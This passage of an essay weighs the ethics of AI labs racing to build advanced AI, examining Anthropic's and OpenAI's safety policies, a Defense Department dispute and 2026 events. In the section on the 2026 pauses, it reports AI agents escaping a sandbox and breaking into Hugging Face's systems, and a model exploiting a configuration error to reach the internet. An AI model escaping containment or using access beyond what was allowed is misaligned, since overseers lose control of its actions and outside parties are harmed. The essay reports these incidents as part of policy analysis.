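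Samin asks what good it does if Anthropic develops a system that kills everyone slightly earlier than OpenAI would have. It does none, so the founders have to argue that Anthropic's system is less likely to kill anyone. Samin also rejects the idea that AGI is coming whether people like it or not. He thinks the companies couldn't continue if everyone knew what well-informed people know about the risks.

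If he is right, entry can do harm by making a ban less likely. Suppose that governments would have a 20 percent chance of banning the work if the careful company stayed out, but only a 10 percent chance if it entered, because the company would then have investors to protect. The risk without entry is 0.8 × 20, or 16 percent, and the risk with entry is 0.9 × 17.5, or 15.75 percent. Entry now lowers the risk by only 0.25 percentage points instead of 2.5, even though nobody has hurried.

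The 10 percent is also the founders' own estimate, and people who think they would run a safety-focused company unusually well are the most likely to found one. The unilateralist's curse applies here much as it does to biologists deciding whether a dangerous organism is safe. If ten groups each consider entering and all would be as risky as the existing companies, the group that most overrates itself is the most likely to go ahead. Its entry would bring no benefit to offset even a small increase in everyone's risk.

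### May anyone impose this risk?

Even if a new developer's entry reduced the total risk, many people would object that nobody has the right to take such a risk with other people's lives. Carlsmith comes close to this view. He thinks no private company should be able to expose everyone alive to such a danger, and that in an ideal world no government could either. He also does not think any developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) acceptably safe.

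He also denies that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the danger of building it. He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He adds that people can use this reasoning badly, for instance when they say that others will build it and they want "to be part of the action". If he is right, a company trying to build superintelligence can't justify its work by the diseases it might cure if its worse-actor argument fails. One reader took the essay as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic.

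The objection about rights is that AI companies need consent from the people they put at risk. A patient with a fatal disease may agree to an operation that has a 10 percent chance of killing her, but a surgeon may not operate without her agreement, however good the odds. Most of the people AI companies put at risk have never agreed to the risk, and many have never heard of the companies.

A defender can reply that the world resembles the crowded market in Christensen's example, where Anne throws the more accurate gun without asking the bystanders. If the first calculation is right, entry lowers the risk to every person alive from 20 percent to 17.5 percent, so it might be in everyone's interest. This is a better position than George's, because he couldn't say that taking the job would make each of his possible victims safer. But Anne has a few seconds to act and is sure that Ben will throw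 his gun if she doesn't, whereas an AI company has years to ask legislatures for permission or for a law that stops everyone.

The numbers are also less impressive as a lesser-evil justification. In the first calculation, the entrant replaces 5 percentage points of its rivals' risk with 2.5 of its own, so it removes twice as much risk as it adds. That ratio is at the bottom of the range 80,000 Hours suggested even for harm that is only a side effect.

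In *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander asks whether there is a moral rule against supporting even the least irresponsible AI company. His best attempt at a general principle is that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the rule has broken down so badly that following it means losing to those who don't. This allows Ukraine to keep an army, though a world without armies would be better. With tens of thousands of people already working for AI companies, Alexander thinks any rule against supporting them has thoroughly broken down. But he notices that the same principle would let someone take a job as a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others.

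His exception is close to Kavka's defensive violation, and it applies better to Ukraine than to a founder. Ukraine could lose its independence by disarming, whereas in 2015 Altman had no AI company to lose, and Google threatened him no more than it threatened anyone else. Someone who founds a company to protect humanity has to rely on the worse-actor argument and show that the results will be better.

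The camp exists to harm its prisoners, and every guard helps it do so. AI companies don't aim at catastrophe, which is a good reason to judge their employees less harshly than camp guards. But that isn't enough to make the work permissible, because the law and ordinary morality also condemn people who recklessly endanger others.

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that working for a dangerous company breaks a moral rule only if the worker believes the company is likely to cause great harm. The reply is right that critics shouldn't treat honest disagreement about the danger as wrongdoing. But on this view, Carlsmith could be breaking the rule because he takes the danger very seriously, while a colleague who never thought about it could not. A drunk driver who feels safe is still reckless, and people who build a technology that many experts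 call dangerous have a similar duty to find out whether it is.

Carlsmith considers another argument for stopping. If every company should want to avoid the race, perhaps each should act as it wants all of them to act, and refuse to race. He answers that some competitors apparently intend to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't make them stop. Pitt's opponents could correctly have said much the same about Portugal. But Anthropic's permission to race, like the permission to build a bomb against Germany, depends on facts that may change. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when the company should drop out on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

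### How to tell which company is safer

The argument depends on the entrant being safer than its rivals, and founders are poor judges of that. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and published the pause letter that Musk signed, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

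These grades give Anthropic's founders some support, since their company scored highest, but much less support for having left OpenAI, which received the same letter grade. They count against Musk, whose company, xAI, scored well below the one he said he was protecting the world from. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had also praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025. But the panel graded policies, published documents and current practices. A company could do well on all of these and still lose control of a system far more capable than today's, so nobody can convert a C+ and a D into risks of 10 and 20 percent.

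Comparing companies by their reported accidents can mislead, because some companies find and report more of their accidents than others. Suppose that two companies' models each break into outside systems ten times during safety tests. If one company finds and reports six of its break-ins while the other reports one, the more honest company will look six times worse. The number of accidents also depends on how many tests each company runs and how capable its models are.

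Better evidence would come from outside evaluators who ran the same tests on every company's models and could publish the results without the companies' permission. Companies would also have to report accidents under a common rule, so that none could look safer by not reporting them. Even then, the tests would cover only existing models, while the founders' argument is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

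A company's sacrifices are better evidence of caution than its policies, because a company that only wants to look careful has less reason to make them. Carlsmith believes that Anthropic once made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier of AI forward. Some evidence suggests that early investors took this to be a commitment, and the company has since released some of the most capable models in the world. Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic necessarily broke a promise, since it may have been sincerely reluctant and then changed its mind. For the calculation, though, a sincere founder who later gives way to competition may be about as dangerous as one who never meant to hold back.

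## AI safety commitments that depend on competitors

A company that started developing AI to be more careful than its competitors has to decide, with each new model, how careful it can be and still compete. Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will use. Anthropic and OpenAI both say in theirs that their own requirements may depend on what other developers do.

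### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

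Version 3.0 replaced the pledge on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever anyone else does, and separately lists stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it might need later were probably beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had said that its highest standard for protecting a model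 from theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the pledge because of misconduct it expected, and it had introduced its existing safeguards on its own without undue burden.

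The company could have kept the pledge in name by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet. It says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit for changing the text openly instead. But finding that a promise might be hard to keep is a weak reason to drop it, because people had relied on the pledge for exactly those occasions when pausing would be hard.

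### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
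- **Everyone is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their safeguards.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay.

The first two commitments leave a large gap, which includes the situation in which the public has most to fear. Suppose three companies are a few months apart and one of them is careless. Neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and not every company is careful.

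The gap became a practical concern in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American regulators on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, it matters a great deal whether its competitors will too. Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic probably doesn't have clear evidence that it is alone.

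Both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when the evidence about competitors is clear or strong, so they do not require it to delay when that evidence is uncertain. Christensen instead put the burden of proof on British ministers, because he thought the arms sales were presumptively wrong. If building a dangerous model without adequate safeguards is also presumptively wrong, Anthropic should have to show that a careless competitor is close behind.

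Other parts of the policy are closer to this. If Anthropic judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and defends its own work partly by saying that it adds little to that risk, it must publish an explanation of how its safeguards compare with those of competitors, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve. Wisor gives George similar duties of public condemnation and support for regulation, but also a duty to compensate victims, which has no equivalent in the policy.

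Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but a company with no safety policy has the same freedom.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI calls its rules the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions:

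1. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

Unlike Anthropic's change, this clause applies only after a competitor has acted, but Fortune (2025) reported that it still drew criticism. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach, so the clause may change. OpenAI was still using the framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, where it classified a model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk for the first time.

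The fourth condition sounds reassuring, but it protects people less than the third. Suppose a competitor's safeguards stop 50 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, while OpenAI's stop 99 percent. A determined attacker tries both models, and needs only one to help him. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, his chance of success is

1 − (0.5 × 0.99) = 50.5 percent.

If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 60 percent of attempts, they are still more protective than the competitor's. But the attacker's chance rises to

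1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70 percent.

The risk stays the same only if the competitor's model already helps everyone who asks and is as useful to them as OpenAI's would be. OpenAI would have to show something close to that to satisfy its third condition.

Google DeepMind took a similar view in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework twice, most recently in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. The same criticism would apply to any company that decided for itself whether its competitors were careless enough to release it from a safeguard.

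### Kavka's restrictions and the public

A company that used OpenAI's clause would be relaxing a rule because a competitor had already broken it. This looks like a defensive violation, which Kavka allows only under four restrictions. His discussion of Lockheed helps illustrate them.

The clause mostly satisfies the first condition, that no authority effectively enforces the rule. Even California's SB 53 doesn't specify how strong developers' safeguards must be.

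It is less clear that OpenAI would be vulnerable to the competitor. Few paying customers want help with a biological weapon, so a company won't lose many by refusing to give it. Safeguards do cost money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 percent, so a competitor without it could charge less. But a safeguard that delays a release by six months is a much greater handicap.

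Like most large companies, OpenAI would also struggle to meet the third restriction, on vital interests, because its engineers and investors could probably cope without the company.

Even if the developers' interests were vital, they would also have to outweigh the harm to innocent people. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If weaker safeguards added a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that killed 5,000 people, the expected harm would be five deaths, and I can't see how market share could outweigh that.

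The people at risk have broken no rule, unlike the rival bribers in Kavka's widget case. When a developer weakens its safeguards, the careless competitor may lose some customers, but the possible victims include people who have never used either company's products. The competitor cannot give up their protection, just as Muslim soldiers could not give up the protection of a child in Ahmići. OpenAI would have a fair complaint against the competitor, but the competitor's conduct would not entitle OpenAI to endanger anyone else.

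So the company has to argue that relaxing its safeguards would leave the public no worse off, or better off. OpenAI's third condition amounts to the replacement argument, because it requires only that the overall risk not rise meaningfully. Anthropic makes the more ambitious worse-actor argument that the world could be less safe if a developer paused alone.

### What a lone pause costs

Many people who want AI development to slow down accept part of Anthropic's argument. According to Fudan University's summary of one report, a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, because that laboratory would fall behind without making the world much safer. The report proposes that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together, if each can verify that the others have stopped.

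But whether a lone pause does more harm than good depends on how long it lasts and what the company does with the time. Suppose that a careful company's system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it continued at once, and a less careful competitor's would carry 20 percent. If the careful company continues, it has a 75 percent chance of finishing first, and the overall risk is

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5 percent.

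If it pauses for safety work, its own risk falls to 5 percent, but the competitor's chance of finishing first rises to *x*. The overall risk becomes

5(1 − *x*) + 20*x* = 5 + 15*x* percent.

Pausing is safer as long as *x* is below one half. The pause could nearly double the competitor's chance of winning, from 25 percent to almost 50, and still be worthwhile. (As in the earlier calculations, I assume that only the first system matters.)

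Anthropic's old pledge had no time limit. If a safeguard was impossible without government help, the company might have had to pause until the help came, by which time *x* could be close to one. That is a good argument against an unlimited pause, but not against a short one. Anthropic could have promised to stop for three months at each threshold, whatever its competitors did, and to publish what it learned. The worse-actor argument holds only if the agent has no better option, and the company's explanation doesn't rule this one out.

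How much a developer loses by coming second also matters. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one of Anthropic's critics complained about the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei seems less sure. In a footnote to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that a company can still raise safety standards somewhat without being the leader, though less powerfully. If he is right, a careful company that pauses and falls behind loses only some of its influence.

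### How the promises affect each other

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that after Anthropic dropped its pledge, many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and some had stopped believing any laboratory's safety promises. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

One company's decision to invoke its condition could also trigger another's. If a small developer released a high-risk model with poor safeguards, OpenAI could confirm this and relax its own safeguards. Anthropic could then say that its largest competitor had lowered its standards, so its own promise, which assumed that everyone would be careful, no longer applied. A fourth company could then cite the other three. Every company after the first could truthfully say that another had lowered its standards earlier.

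OpenAI's third condition might not prevent this, because each step could be too small to increase the overall risk "meaningfully". In Glover's example, the bandits take one bean at a time, but the villagers still end up with no lunch. A better condition would consider the combined effect on risk of all the adjustments that companies had made since the first one.

Conditional promises can also lead competitors to adopt safer practices. Anthropic says that its original policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. His evidence is his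 own recollection, but the mechanism is plausible and would help offset the danger that an extra competitor makes everyone hurry.

When two companies each promise to be careful as long as the other is, they can end up both careful or both careless. The outcome depends partly on how careful they are at the start and what each can find out about the other. A company that can't check how careful its competitor is has to guess, and it benefits from guessing that the competitor is careless.

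### A contract with the Defense Department

Anthropic refused a US Defense Department demand in the same week that it gave up its pledge to pause. OpenAI was prepared to negotiate over the same demand.

The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said the company would not give up either exclusion. He thought current AI was too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, but he didn't reject them in principle, and he supported other military uses, including foreign intelligence. The department said it had no interest in using Claude for either excluded purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful things the military may do.

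The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Within hours Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks.

OpenAI said it had kept the same two limits and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. But its published contract language allowed all lawful purposes. It barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department writes its own policy, so this protects less than the exclusion Anthropic wanted. OpenAI relied more on practical controls, such as running the models only on cloud servers, where it could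 maintain its own safeguards. In early March, after heavy criticism, Altman conceded the company had rushed the announcement, and OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's refusal may have made a difference even though OpenAI was ready to supply the service. The refusal would have protected nobody if OpenAI had supplied the same service on the same terms, but the terms were still changing. The dispute made the limits a public issue, and OpenAI strengthened its own limits within days. Nobody can say how much of this was due to Anthropic, though it is hard to imagine OpenAI facing the same pressure if Anthropic had quietly signed.

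Even if a competitor could have fully replaced it, Anthropic would have had little reason to accept, apart from the money. Anthropic could have made a worse-actor argument that it would restrain the department from inside. But the department was asking Anthropic to give up its restraints, so the company could have offered less restraint than British ministers claimed to offer in Yemen.

The refusal was expensive for Anthropic. It sued in March, with mixed results in court. Later that year, a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* still referred to a "Pentagon blacklist", although Anthropic had just expanded its business with the civilian side of government.

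A critic could ask why Anthropic let competition override its promise to pause but not its objections to surveillance. The best answer is probably that the two decisions involve different wrongs. A catastrophe would be equally bad whichever company caused it, so a pause that made one more likely would defeat its own purpose. Mass surveillance would be somebody else's deliberate wrong, and Anthropic would be complicit if it supplied the tools, whatever OpenAI did. This position is consistent, but it suggests that Anthropic accepts some constraints regardless of competitors. In its safety policy, it promises to maintain its present safeguards against weapons misuse whatever competitors do, but it sets no fixed limit on the total risk it may impose.

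### The pauses of 2026

Later that year the companies showed that they could stop some work without a joint agreement. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training. In September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

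On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and accepts that its new requirements slow its releases.

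These decisions are good evidence that one company can stop despite competition, but weaker evidence that companies will stop when it matters most. The training pauses lasted days or weeks and followed incidents in which the companies' own models had got out of control. A company has selfish reasons to stop after its software has attacked another firm. Stopping would be harder if its model had not yet caused an incident and a competitor was about to release something similar.

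Other releases continued. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI hoped that defenders would fix such flaws before attackers found them. Limiting access to vetted customers is a safeguard, but OpenAI planned to expand that access within weeks.

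### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's; that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI; and that the United States try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. Altman agreed with the general aim and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment.

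This is how a race to the top is meant to begin, with one company acting first and another following. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. A pledge to match is worth less than the evaluators themselves, but if evaluators do start work at several companies, they could provide the independent check that the conditional promises lack. Anthropic would then no longer have to guess whether its competitors' safeguards were strong.

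METR, an outside non-profit that studies AI capabilities, has already given some idea of what evaluators might find. On 5 November it reported on a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that Anthropic had redacted a lot, partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason may well be sound, but the redactions make the findings harder for outsiders to check.

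People could fairly accuse Amodei of calling for a slowdown while his company sped up. As in Aikin's example of the father who smokes, this inconsistency doesn't show that the advice is wrong. Amodei could also say that he wants everyone to slow down together and never promised to do it alone. But opponents of abolition made much the same argument about France and the Netherlands, and Pitt replied that some country had to go first.

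Anthropic did go first to a limited extent at the end of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of restraint than the summer's pauses, because the company acted before anything went wrong and without waiting for a competitor.

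Amodei considers six weeks substantial given how close the leading American companies are. It is less substantial beside METR's finding. If Anthropic works at twice last year's pace for a year but loses six weeks, it still makes as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that its measurements arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

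Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. That gap is a reason not to stop indefinitely, but it would leave American companies room to slow down together for several months.

He now wants Congress to require some of this. His proposals include compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and regulators who could block both releases and internal training. Such a law would weaken every argument that depends on careless competitors, at least for companies it covers, so by Wisor's test of sincerity Anthropic should welcome it. Anthropic's record on this is disputed. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained in October that a draft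 bill it had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. thezvi reports that Amodei answered by listing choices that had hurt Anthropic a good deal, including the clash with the Defense Department and its support for California's safety law. thezvi agreed that they had, but did not think the draft bill was clearly better than passing nothing.
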